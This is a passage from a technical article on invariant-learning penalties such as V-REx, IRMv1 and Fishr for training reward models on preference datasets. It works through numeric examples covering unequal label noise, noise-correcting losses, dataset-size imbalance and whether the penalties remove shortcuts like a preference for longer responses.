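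The effect on IRMv1 depends on whether the same pair would get the same distribution of labels in both sources. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) studies the case where it would, but one source contains more hard examples. In that case, V-REx fails to find the model that uses only stable features, whereas IRMv1 can accept it, as in the earlier example with true margins of 3 and 1. Both methods have problems when the annotators themselves are noisier in one source, and a developer cannot tell which situation a mixture of datasets is in by comparing risks alone.

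Krueger and colleagues consider it "not overly restrictive" to assume that the process generating the target never changes. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues say they think human annotation will give stable expected labels if the process is nearly deterministic and shared across sources. Preference labelling is often noisy and differs between sources.

### A shortcut that copies the mistakes

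The wrong variable in the linear experiment was an effect of the target, and preference data can contain such effects too. Liu and colleagues mention that some annotators, such as those who worked on Meta's Llama 3 models, could edit their preferred response to improve it. If editing leaves a recognisable trace, such as a certain turn of phrase, that trace appears in the response recorded as preferred, even when the annotator chose the wrong one.

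To see what the penalties do with it, add a trace to the example with flip rates of 10% and 35%. The response with the trace is the recorded winner in 70% of pairs in both sources, and given the recorded label, the trace is independent of quality. The numbers are again invented. The reward model now has a weight for quality and a weight for the trace:

| β | Quality weight | Trace weight |
|---|---|---|
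| 0 | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.85 |

The risks are equal only when the quality weight is zero, because quality predicts the label better in A than in B. The trace predicts the label equally well in both, so V-REx keeps the trace and gradually reduces the quality weight to zero.

This time the rankings change. The pooled model gives quality the larger weight, so it ranks every pair correctly despite the noise in its training labels. At β = 10 the penalised model gives the trace the larger weight, so the trace decides every pair in which it conflicts with quality. On new responses where the trace is unrelated to quality, the pooled model still ranks every pair correctly, while the penalised model gets half of them wrong.

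Switching to IRMv1 or Fishr does not help. A model that uses only the trace predicts a 70% chance of winning, which is correct on both sources, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. The only other model with a zero penalty is the constant reward, because the other solutions Kamath and colleagues found appear only when the stable feature agrees with the label much more than 70% of the time. With a large enough λ, IRMv1 therefore also selects the trace. The uncentred Fishr penalty is zero for the trace-only model as well, since its squared errors are the same on both sources. All three penalties favour features whose link with the recorded label is stable across sources, but the link between quality and the recorded label varies when annotators differ in care.

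## Can the penalties be corrected for unequal label noise?

In the example with flip rates of 10% and 35%, V-REx and IRMv1 shrink the reward scale towards zero even though the data contain no shortcut. A developer who knows how noisy each source is can try to correct for it before computing the penalty.

### Subtracting the noise floor

If every pair in a source has the same flip rate ε, the best possible model gives the better response a probability of 1 − ε. The risk of that model is the source's noise floor,

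H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε),

which is 0.325 for source A and 0.647 for source B. V-REx can then penalise the variance of the excess risks, R_e − H(ε_e), instead of the variance of the risks.

At a margin of m, B's risk exceeds A's by 0.25m, and B's floor exceeds A's by 0.322, so the excess risks are equal at m = 1.29. Pooled training gives a margin of 1.24, so even an unlimited β raises it only from 1.24 to 1.29. The constant reward no longer has zero penalty, because its excess risk is 0.368 on A but only 0.046 on B, where the labels carry little information.

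The correction also helps in the example with a trace that marks the recorded winner, where plain V-REx drives the quality weight to zero. With the floors subtracted, the quality weight rises from 1.24 to 1.50 and the trace weight stays at 0.85, so quality still decides every pair, although the trace remains in the model. The correction has no effect on IRMv1 or Fishr, because subtracting a constant from a risk doesn't change its gradient.

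The floor must take the text of each pair into account. The entropy of the labels ignoring the inputs is log 2 for every source, so subtracting it has no effect, as with the variance of the labels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* leaves open whether a better-designed variant could handle unequal noise in the target.

### Comparing each source with its own best model

If the flip rate is unknown, one can train a separate model on each source and use its risk as that source's floor. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) apply this idea in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They define a model's regret on a source as its risk minus the lowest risk that any model of the same class achieves there, and they minimise the largest regret across sources instead of the largest risk.

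Their motivating example has two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must estimate both sources with the same number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its risk is the expected squared error. Worst-case training picks 0.6 because its largest risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Most of that risk is noise in the second source that no estimate could avoid. Regret is the risk on a source minus the risk of the better of the two estimates for that source. The largest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and only 0.03 for 0.3. The estimate 0.3 is also much closer overall to the two true means, 0.1 and 0.5.

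To train such a model, Agarwal and Zhang first fit the best model for each source. They then repeatedly fit a model to a weighted mixture of the sources and raise the weights of those with high regret. On the sources with flip rates of 10% and 35%, minimax regret gives a margin of 1.29, the same as V-REx with the floors subtracted and an unlimited β.

But a source's own best model uses shortcuts too. In the original length example, the best model for A has a risk of 0.277 and the best model for B has 0.415, because length predicts the label better in A. The difference of 0.139 is close to the 0.137 gap between the pooled model's risks. Subtracting each source's best risk therefore makes the pooled model's risks nearly equal, but gives the quality-only model, whose risks were originally equal, a gap of 0.139. With an unlimited β, V-REx would raise the length weight from 1.73 to 1.76.

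Minimax regret gives the same 1.76. Like group DRO, it can't reduce the length weight below 1.39. This follows from a result by Arjovsky and colleagues, who prove that, under standard conditions, the solution to worst-case training with any fixed baselines is a stationary point of some non-negatively weighted sum of the source risks. V-REx can reduce the length weight further, but only if the baselines don't remove the length gap.

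Agarwal and Zhang also interpret IRM as a limit on regret. But IRM measures regret only against predictors that use the same features, so a model that uses only quality has no regret in that sense.

Regret can also be a poor guide when there is no shortcut, as a second example in the same paper shows. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two sources, another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has risks of 0 and 1. Because the third model has zero risk on the first source, the first two have regrets of 0.5 and just over 0.5 there. Minimax regret narrowly picks the first model, although its risk on the second source is much higher than the second model's.

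### A separate reward scale for each source

Under the temperature model, noisier annotators behave as if every true margin were smaller. It seems natural to give each source its own trainable scale s_e and compute its loss from s_eΔ. Doubling all scores and halving every s_e leaves s_eΔ unchanged, so the developer fixes one of the scales at 1. All sources then share one reward function but can differ in confidence.

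This makes the scalar version of IRMv1 useless, because fitting s_e sets the derivative it penalises to zero for every reward function. For example, a model that ranks responses only by length would have zero penalty, because its two fitted scales would let it correctly predict that the longer response wins 90% of the time in A and 80% in B.

The last-layer version of IRMv1 keeps most of its conditions, because a separate scale removes only one per source. The scalar version still constrains the reward function if the scales are set independently of the training loss. For example, if check questions show that B's annotators have a temperature parameter of 0.5, the developer can fix s_B at 0.5 and test whether the reward function has the right scale on both sources.

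The V-REx penalty is still nonzero when each source has its own scale. With flip rates of 10% on A and 35% on B, the separately fitted margins are 2.20 and 0.62, and each source's risk falls to its noise floor. The gap in risk is then 0.32, slightly more than the 0.31 under pooled training. Also subtracting each source's noise floor from its risk would close the gap. On the length-only model, separate scales leave a gap of 0.175, so V-REx can still detect that shortcut.

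For Fishr, separate scales reverse the gap in gradient variance between the sources. The gradient for a shared weight now contains the factor s_e, so the source with the larger scale has larger gradients. If the shared quality weight is 1, the gradient variance rises from 0.09 to 0.43 on A and falls from 0.23 to 0.09 on B.

### A loss that cancels flips on average

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss itself. Their method was designed mainly for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they show that it applies to reward models too. Let Δ be the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser, and ℓ(Δ) the pairwise loss. The corrected loss is

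[(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) − ε · ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct label. Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, it simplifies to

ℓ(Δ) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · Δ.

The correction subtracts 0.125 times the margin for a pair in A and 1.17 times the margin for a pair in B. This is equivalent to replacing each label y with (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In B, labels of 1 and 0 become 2.17 and −1.17, which average to the correct label over many flips.

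With this loss, both sources have an expected risk of log(1 + e^(−m)), so the V-REx penalty is zero at every margin. The conflict in IRMv1 disappears too, because the same scale is now best for both sources. That scale is infinite in this example because the correct labels always favour the better response. If careful annotators chose the better response only 95% of the time, the best scale would be log 19 ≈ 2.94.

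Scaling the labels by 1/(1 − 2ε) makes Fishr worse because it multiplies the gradient variance by the square of that factor. In the example, the variances go from 0.09 and 0.23 to 0.14 and 2.53, and the Fishr penalty, which squares their difference, grows about 300-fold. This can be corrected when flips are equally likely on every pair, because the extra variance in the label is then always ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)². Multiplying this by the source's mean squared feature difference gives the amount to subtract from each entry of v_e. In the example, the subtraction reduces both variances to zero.

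The stretched labels also inflate the V-REx penalty on small batches. Random error in the source risks adds to their variance, so it raises the average penalty even if the true risks are equal. With 32 pairs per source, this error adds 0.021m² to the corrected penalty. The uncorrected penalty averages 0.018m², including its own sampling error, so the correction would shrink the reward scale more than the noise did. The correction helps only with about 38 or more pairs per source. Multiplying risk gaps from two independent batches would avoid the problem, as multiplying derivatives from two batches does for IRMv1.

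Noisier labels also require more training data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as training on clean labels, a factor of 1.6 for A and 11 for B. Their experiments suggest that the correction can be worth the extra data. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of movie-review pairs, trained a reward model, and used it to train a small language model to write positive reviews. A separate sentiment model scored these reviews 0.78 on average with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 after training on clean labels.

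However, the corrected loss has no lower bound. As the margin grows, a pair's gradient weight falls towards zero under the ordinary loss, but under the corrected loss it never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). For B, this minimum is 1.17, which is higher than any weight the ordinary loss gives. A network that can memorise individual pairs could therefore keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by widening the margin towards every recorded label, right or wrong.

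A safer alternative is to put the flips into the predicted probability and minimise

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)].

Xu and colleagues use this form and compare its gradients with those of the unbiased loss. Suppose the model gives the recorded winner of a pair in B only a 5% chance. The ordinary loss weights this pair's gradient by 0.95 and the unbiased loss by 2.12. The loss that includes label flips in the probability weights it by only 0.04, because it treats the label as probably wrong. This form corrects IRMv1, since the true reward function has the right scale on every source. It doesn't correct V-REx, because the lowest expected loss on each source is still its noise floor, and V-REx would have to subtract that floor.

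### Estimating the flip rates

All of these corrections depend on label-noise rates, which preference datasets seldom include. One rate per source is often enough to start with. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pool of annotators can be treated as a single annotator with their average reliability.

One way to estimate the flip rate is to have two annotators label the same pairs. With 500 repeated pairs, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points for A and 3.7 for B. But annotators also disagree on close pairs without making mistakes. Such disagreement belongs in a noise floor, which includes every kind of unpredictability, but the flip-corrected loss would treat it as error and push the margins too high.

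Repeat labels work well with a version of V-REx that uses squared error instead of log loss. If a share π of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, two annotators disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), and the lowest possible squared error, or floor, is π(1 − π). The floor is therefore half the disagreement rate, even if the noise varies from pair to pair. In the example, the floors are 0.09 and 0.2275, and the errors above them are equal at exactly the pooled margin of 1.24. For log loss, the agreement rate determines the floor only to within a range. Agreement of 82%, as in A, is compatible with any floor from 0.250 to 0.325.

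Agreement has the same weakness as regret. If A's annotators agree more because they all prefer long answers, their agreement lowers A's estimated floor and hides the gap that length causes.

Check questions, whose answers the developer already knows, avoid this problem if those answers are right. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, with clear answers and the same format as ordinary questions. They select the candidates on which a reward model is most confident and suggest that experts then filter them. In a test with 90 annotators, these questions separated careful from careless annotators better than explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option".

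A hundred check questions would give a standard error of 3 percentage points for A and 4.8 for B. The questions are also easier than ordinary pairs, so annotators who follow the temperature model would make fewer mistakes on them, and the estimate of label noise would be too low. If the reward model that selects the questions relies on length, many of the selected pairs may be ones where the better response is also the longer one.

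A third option is to have experts relabel a random sample from each source. In the length example, correct labels would show that annotators in A and B choose the better response equally often. The estimated floors would be the same, and V-REx would still penalise the length gap. But experts also make mistakes, and if they are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the original annotators, the estimated flip rates in the noise example become 14% and 36.5%.

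The next table shows how errors in the flip rates affect floor subtraction. The last column gives the margin at which the V-REx penalty is zero:

| Assumed rate for A | Assumed rate for B | Difference in floors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 35% (correct) | 0.322 | 1.29 |
| 5% | 35% | 0.449 | 1.80 |
| 15% | 35% | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.286 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.348 | 1.39 |
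| 14% | 36.5% | 0.251 | 1.01 |

Errors in the cleaner source's assumed flip rate matter more, because the floor changes fastest when the flip rate is low. With the flip-corrected loss, errors in the noisier source's rate matter most. Assuming a flip rate of 40% for B instead of 35% lowers B's expected risk by 0.25m, which creates a gap as large as the original in the opposite direction. Assuming 30% leaves half the original gap.

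Some methods estimate the noise during training. Cao and colleagues compute the probability that each label is correct, given the model's prediction and the annotator's current estimated reliability, and weight the loss by it. They then set each annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities and repeat both steps. They prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match the true preferences and are not always 1/2. In tests with artificial noise, estimates from a small language model were close to the true values, for one annotator and for two. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* proposes another robust loss, Hölder-DPO, for estimating the clean data distribution from noisy feedback.

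The condition on the model's probabilities is a problem when there are shortcuts. Consider a length-only model that gives the longer response an 85% chance in every pair. The longer response wins 80% of the time in B, so the procedure would estimate a flip rate of 7% there and zero in A. If the model then adjusts its length weight, it can fit both sources perfectly with a 90% chance for the longer response and a flip rate of 12.5% in B. The difference between the sources in how often the longer response wins would then be attributed to label noise. In a model that also uses quality, this explanation would be less plausible because quality is equally predictive in both sources. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

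Chowdhury and colleagues instead tune the flip rate by validation. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, and 0.1 worked best. Uniform flips lower every model's measured accuracy but don't change the expected order of the models, so noisy validation labels are still useful for choosing between them. But a model that uses a shortcut also does well on validation pairs that contain the shortcut.

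### When noise depends on the pair

Correcting with a single flip rate per source can leave a large error even if that rate is the source's exact average. In the earlier example with an average flip rate of 35%, the rate was 50% on close pairs and 20% on easy ones, and the noise added 0.325 to the risk. Correcting every pair for a 35% flip rate subtracts too much from the easy pairs and too little from the close ones. The corrected risk ends up 0.375 too low, which is a slightly larger error than the noise caused.

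Floor subtraction is less sensitive. The true floor in that example is 0.597, compared with 0.647 for a uniform flip rate of 35%. For squared error, half the disagreement rate would still give the exact floor.

The trace example breaks the flip-corrected loss in a different way. The trace follows the recorded label, so it carries information about which labels were flipped. This violates the correction's assumption that the text carries no such information. As the weight on the trace grows, the corrected risk on B falls without limit.

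Xu and colleagues predict a flip rate for each pair. Their model's inputs include the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, so it can learn that annotators make more mistakes when the responses are long or differ greatly in length. But none of its inputs depends on the order of the responses, so it can't represent annotators who make mistakes mainly when the better response is the shorter one, which is the pattern that a preference for longer responses produces.

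## What happens when one dataset is much larger than another?

A source's risk is never known exactly during training. Each step estimates it from a few pairs, and some sources have far more pairs to offer than others:

| Dataset | Pairs |
|---|---|
| SynPref-40M, curated part | 26,000,000 |
| InternLM2 reward data | 2,400,000 |
| SHP, full version | 385,000 |
| Arena human preferences | 155,577 |
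| Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2 | 80,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 |

The first two figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered SynPref-40M from more than 40 public sources, starting with the 80,000 Skywork pairs. *Patterning in Practice* still used those pairs in 2026. The SHP figure comes from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025), the Arena figure from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, and the HelpSteer figures from Wang and colleagues.

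A dataset's size is often related to how it was labelled. For example, only about 1 million SynPref pairs went through the stage that involved human annotators, and an automatic stage handled the rest. Weighting sources by size therefore also favours cheap labels over expensive ones.

### Training with the penalty set to zero

Pooled training weights each source by its size, but V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr, as published, add or average the source risks regardless of size. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* says that V-REx with β = 0 recovers pooled training, but under the paper's formulas this holds only when the sources are the same size. Ramé and colleagues avoid the mismatch by defining ERM as the unweighted average of the source risks and drawing equally sized batches from every source.

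A developer who compares V-REx with an ordinary reward model trained on a shuffled pool changes both the penalty and the weighting of the sources. If source A in the length example has 100,000 pairs and source B has 1,000, weighting the sources equally makes each pair in B count 100 times as much as each pair in A.

*Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) samples source e with probability proportional to n_e^(1/τ), where n_e is the source's size. A temperature τ of 1 gives size-proportional sampling, a very high τ gives nearly equal sampling, and values in between fall between the two. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) uses τ = 2, which makes the probability proportional to the square root of the size. The robot paper raises τ from 1 to 5 during training, so small datasets appear more often towards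 the end.

The next table shows the results of applying these rules to A and B with no penalty. "Effective pairs" means the number of equally weighted pairs that would estimate an average common to both sources with the same precision.

| Sampling | Share of B | Weight of a B pair relative to an A pair | Effective pairs | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (τ = 1) | 1.0% | 1 | 101,000 | 2.19 |
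| τ = 2 | 9.1% | 10 | 60,500 | 2.10 |
| τ = 5 | 28.5% | 40 | 11,600 | 1.91 |
| Equal | 50% | 100 | 3,960 | 1.73 |

Moving from proportional to equal sampling lowers the length weight from 2.19 to 1.73, which someone could mistake for an effect of the penalty. Whether the weight falls or rises depends on which source is larger. If B had the 100,000 pairs, equal sampling would raise the weight from 1.39 to 1.73. Equal sampling loses precision in both cases, which also affects what the model learns about quality.

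Equal weighting also depends on how the developer divides the data into sources. HelpSteer3-Preference has four subsets of 4,918 to 18,638 pairs each. Counting them as four sources instead of one gives the dataset four times the total weight in the sum of risks. This choice doesn't affect pooled training.

### Sampling noise in the V-REx penalty

Unequal sizes matter more for the penalty than for the average loss, because random error in the measured risks inflates their variance.

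Write the measured risk of source e as R_e + ξ_e, where the errors ξ_e are independent, average to zero and have standard errors s_e. The errors add their own mean square to the variance across m sources. Subtracting the overall mean removes a fraction 1/m of that. The expected penalty is therefore

Var(R_1, …, R_m) + ((m − 1)/m) · (1/m) Σ_e s_e².

If the losses of individual pairs have a standard deviation of u, then s_e² = u²/b_e for a batch with b_e pairs from source e. For the length-only model, u is about 0.6. With 16 pairs from each of two sources, noise adds ½ × 0.36/16 ≈ 0.011 to the penalty, which is more than the 0.0075 that comes from the model's real gap. The two amounts are equal at about 25 pairs per source.

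This extra term is harmful because it grows with the reward scale. It is zero for the constant reward, whose loss is log 2 on every pair, and 0.007 for the quality-only model, which has no real gap. At β = 40, roughly the strength at which V-REx selects quality over length in that example, batches of 16 pairs per source would cut the best weight of a quality-only model from 1.10 to 0.52. The developer would see a less confident reward model and might blame label noise.

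Sampling batches in proportion to dataset size makes this much worse. A random batch of 32 pairs from the pool of 101,000 has a 73% chance of containing none from B, which leaves no gap to measure. If it contains one pair from B, the noise adds about 0.09 to the penalty, twelve times the real value.

The total number of pairs in B is less of a problem. A single batch is too small to reveal the length-only model's gap of 0.17, but over all 1,000 pairs in B the standard error of the risk is only 0.019, which is small enough to reveal it.

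### Half-batches for IRMv1

The IRMv1 penalty has the same bias. If the measured derivative on source e is D_e + ξ_e, where the error ξ_e has mean zero and variance s_e², its expected square is D_e² + s_e². The penalty sums these squares over the sources without subtracting a mean, so each s_e² is included in full.

For the length-only model, reversing a label changes both the loss and the derivative by the size of the margin, so the derivatives of individual pairs also have a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 16 pairs per source, noise adds 2 × 0.36/16 = 0.045 to a true penalty of 0.015. The noise is therefore three times the true penalty, compared with one and a half times for V-REx, and the two become equal only at about 50 pairs per source.

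Multiplying derivatives from two independent batches, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, removes the bias. Call the two errors ξ and ξ′. Then

E[(D + ξ)(D + ξ′)] = D²,

because each error averages to zero and the two are unrelated. In their sample code, they shuffle the examples from a source, split them into alternate halves, average the derivative over each half and multiply the averages.

The formula in the text of *Invariant Risk Minimization* instead multiplies the derivatives example by example and adds up the products. This is also unbiased apart from a constant factor, but noisier. With eight pairs in each half, the average of the individual products has a standard deviation of 0.13 for the length-only model, compared with 0.05 for the product of the averages, which the code uses. The true squared derivative is 0.0075, so the code's version is clearly preferable.

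The same method removes the bias from V-REx, using gaps in risk instead of derivatives, but it doesn't remove the noise. With 16 pairs from each source, the V-REx estimate for the length-only model averages the correct 0.0075, but its standard deviation is 0.029, and about 40% of batches give a negative penalty. On those steps, training pushes the risks further apart. The errors cancel only over many steps, which favours a small learning rate.

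### Why Fishr needs a moving average

Fishr compares gradient variances, and a variance takes more data to estimate than a mean. Most of the variance comes from a few badly predicted pairs. If a model correctly gives the better response a 95% chance of winning, the 5% of pairs in which that response loses contribute 95% of the mean squared gradient. In 44% of batches of 16 such pairs, the better response wins every time, and the measured gradient variance is close to zero.

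Differences in the features add to the noise, because Fishr squares them too. For the quality-only model, a standard error of 10% requires:

- 72 pairs for the risk
- 133 pairs for the mean squared gradient, if every feature difference is +1 or −1
- 600 pairs for the mean squared gradient, if the feature differences follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the model's errors.

Ramé and colleagues smooth the estimates over time instead of enlarging the batch. At step t they compute

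v̄_t = γ · v̄_(t−1) + (1 − γ) · v_t

for each source, with γ = 0.95 by default. If the model changed little from step to step, this average would be as precise as one over 39 independent batches, so 16 pairs per step would do the work of 624.

The moving average also removes most of the bias, for much the same reason as half-batches do. Gradients flow only through the current batch's variance, v_t, while the measured gap between sources comes mainly from earlier batches. The current batch contributes only a fraction 1 − γ of that gap, so the spurious part of the gradient shrinks to a twentieth when γ = 0.95.

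A λ tuned with the moving average doesn't carry over to training without it. Ramé and colleagues divide v̄ by 1 − γ before computing the penalty, to keep the strength of the gradients independent of γ. This restores the derivative with respect to the current batch, but it also makes the gap 20 times larger. Because the penalty squares the gap, the penalty's gradient is 20 times what it would be without smoothing.

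Their experiments on Colored MNIST show how much smoothing can matter. The test source reverses the usual link, so that colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Without moving average | With moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.7% | – |
| V-REx, averaging the risks | 55.2% | 59.9% |
| Fishr | 34.0% | 58.9% |

Without the average, Fishr does little better than ordinary training. V-REx's gain from the average is within the margin of error, as one would expect if risks are easier to estimate. On OfficeHome, a set of object images in four styles, the average raised Fishr's accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.2% and slightly lowered V-REx's. Ramé and colleagues speculate that the average helps mainly when batches are too small to detect a slight difference between sources. In an earlier Colored MNIST experiment with batches of 25,000, Fishr reached 69.5% without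 the average. Length in preference data is more like colour than image style, because sources often differ by a few percentage points in how often the longer response wins.

The average lags some steps behind the model, so after the network drops a shortcut, the penalty keeps discouraging it until the old batches fade from the average.

### Seeing a small source a hundred times

With 16 pairs from each source in every batch, one pass through A's 100,000 pairs takes 6,250 steps. In that time, training goes through B's 1,000 pairs 100 times. A large network can memorise 1,000 labels, so its training risk on B falls without any improvement on new pairs from B.

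Averaging does not help here, because the training risk is measured accurately but is the wrong quantity to use. In the length example, the gap closes if memorisation lowers the pooled model's training risk on B by just 0.137. V-REx then has nothing left to penalise, although the model relies on length as much as before.

With further memorisation, the V-REx penalty increases the model's reliance on length instead of reducing it. Suppose, as a simplification, that memorisation lowers the training risk on B by a fixed amount c. For a length-only model with weight w, the measured gap is 0.1w − c, so the penalty is lowest at w = 10c. If c is 0.2, V-REx pulls the length weight towards 2.0, above the 1.73 that equal weighting gives with no penalty. Length predicts preferences better in A, so relying on it more brings A's risk down towards B's artificially low risk.

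Sagawa and colleagues found that small groups can overfit much more than large ones. On Waterbirds, an image task in which the background is the shortcut, they trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on the weights. Accuracy on the smallest group, which has 56 images, was still 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

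They also tested equal sampling without group DRO. Accuracy on the worst group changed as follows:

| Dataset | Smallest group | Ordinary sampling | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that on MultiNLI equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Repetition can't fully explain the MultiNLI result, because equal sampling shows each member of the smallest group between 21 and 29 times per epoch (as many draws as the dataset has examples) on all three datasets, yet it helped greatly on two of them. All these runs also used early stopping, which limits memorisation.

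### What the remedies cost

One option is to weight the variance by source size, as Lai and Wang's general form of V-REx allows. If p_e is the share of pairs in source e, the penalty becomes Σ_e p_e (R_e − R̄)², where R̄ is the size-weighted mean. A noisy estimate from a tiny source then has little influence on the penalty.

With only two sources, size weighting changes only the strength of the penalty, which becomes p_A · p_B times the squared gap between their risks. For 100,000 and 1,000 pairs, that is about a twenty-fifth of the unweighted penalty, so multiplying β by 25 restores it. With more sources, size weighting makes the penalty less sensitive to small sources that behave differently. A developer would most want the penalty to respond to a small source with an unusual link between length and preference, such as OpenOrca, where chosen responses are much shorter on average than rejected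 ones. OpenOrca makes up only 0.8% of the *RLHF Workflow* mixture. If it alone had a different risk from the other nine sources, size weighting would cut the penalty for that difference to about an eleventh.

Sampling a fixed number of pairs from each source avoids empty batches. The developer can still weight the average loss by source size, so that a penalty weight of zero recovers pooled training. But fixed quotas repeat the pairs in small sources, and raising the quota to reduce noise repeats them more often. In the length example, reducing the V-REx bias to a tenth of the real penalty takes about 250 pairs per source, or 1,000 responses per step, which would go through all of B every four steps.

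*ToolRM* (2025) balances its training set without repeating pairs. It groups candidate pairs by source and strength of preference, keeps every pair in the smallest group, and spreads the remaining quota as evenly as possible over the other groups. This discards data from large sources. Balancing A and B exactly would leave 2,000 of the 101,000 pairs.

The developer can reduce noise with less compute by separating measurement from training. V-REx affects the gradient only through a weight on each source, so the developer can compute those weights from a large sample without backpropagating through it. The same approach works for the derivatives in IRMv1 and the gradient variances in Fishr.

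If that sample consists of held-out pairs, it also corrects for memorisation. Setting aside 200 of B's 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of 0.042, which is enough to detect the pooled model's gap of 0.137 but not a gap half that size. However, this removes a fifth of the training data from a source that already has too little. The held-out risk may also show that B needs more weight, but once the model has memorised B's training pairs and predicts them all confidently, they have almost no gradient left, and extra weight can't restore the lost signal.

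Sagawa and colleagues keep all the data for training and estimate each group's overfitting from its size alone. They add C/√n_e to each group's loss before group DRO picks the largest, where n_e is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The best C on Waterbirds was 2, and a C of 4 overcompensated, improving small groups at the expense of large ones.

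V-REx could use the same term to correct each risk before taking the variance. For A and B, this would shift the gap by 0.028C, so C would have to be about 7 to offset a drop of 0.2 from memorisation. A fixed correction is too large early in training, when the network has memorised nothing, and may be too small later. Neither this correction nor subtracting a noise floor affects IRMv1 or Fishr.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* learns a weight for every training pair instead of one for each source. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small trusted set, by differentiating through the training process. With 6,796 trusted science, mathematics and coding pairs, this cut the loss on new pairs of that kind by 15% compared with equal weights. A large source then gets no advantage from its size unless its pairs are useful. But the method needs a sample of the data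 on which the reward model should do well, and invariant learning is meant for cases where no such sample exists.

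## Does a stronger penalty remove a shortcut or only weaken it?

If a reward model still favours long responses after training with a penalty, a developer can raise the penalty weight. Whether this can reduce the model's weight on length to zero depends on the shape of the penalty near zero. Wang and colleagues work this out in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, borrowing from Landau's theory of phase transitions, which physicists use to describe changes such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at a critical temperature.

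### A model with two parameters

Their simplest model has one feature and two parameters in sequence. The first, w, sets how strongly the network represents the feature, and the second, θ, sets how strongly the output uses it. The feature's overall weight is b = wθ, and the objective is

L₀ − a·b + ½(m + λ₄γ)·b² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ².

The signal a measures how well the feature predicts the label, m is the curvature of the loss, μ is ordinary weight decay, and γ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between sources. λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of two idealised penalties. The λ₂ penalty is quadratic in the parameters, and the λ₄ penalty is quartic because b² = w²θ². The weight that remains after training is

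|b| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Raising the quadratic penalty's strength, λ₂, shrinks the numerator of the feature's weight, which reaches zero at λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ. Raising the quartic penalty's strength, λ₄, only enlarges the denominator, so the weight gets smaller but never reaches zero. In one experiment, a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.133 without a penalty. The quadratic penalty removes the feature at λ₂ = 1.05. With the quartic penalty, the weight is 0.091 at λ₄ = 1.05 and still 0.003 at λ₄ = 100.

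This is because the smallest penalty for splitting a given b between w and θ is √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)) · |b|. An absolute value keeps the same slope down to zero, so a strong enough penalty outweighs the benefit of using the feature. A squared penalty flattens out near zero, while the benefit does not. RVP, which penalises the standard deviation of the risks, can remove length at a finite penalty weight for the same reason.

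### Where the published methods fall

Wang and colleagues expand each published penalty in the same way and read off its lowest-order term:

| Method | Leading term | Predicted effect on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Quartic, if the sources have equal risk at zero weight | Gradual shrinkage |
| Fishr | Quartic | Gradual shrinkage |
| IRMv1 | Quartic, followed by a negative sixth-order term | Uneven shrinkage, with sharp drops at high λ |
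| IGA | Quadratic | Removal at a finite λ |
| Fish | Quadratic, with either sign | Suppression or growth, then instability |

IGA and Fish both compare mean gradients, but IGA's quadratic term is never negative, while the sign of Fish's term depends on whether the feature predicts the label in the same direction on different sources. In the length example, length predicts the label in the same direction in sources A and B, so Fish would strengthen the length feature.

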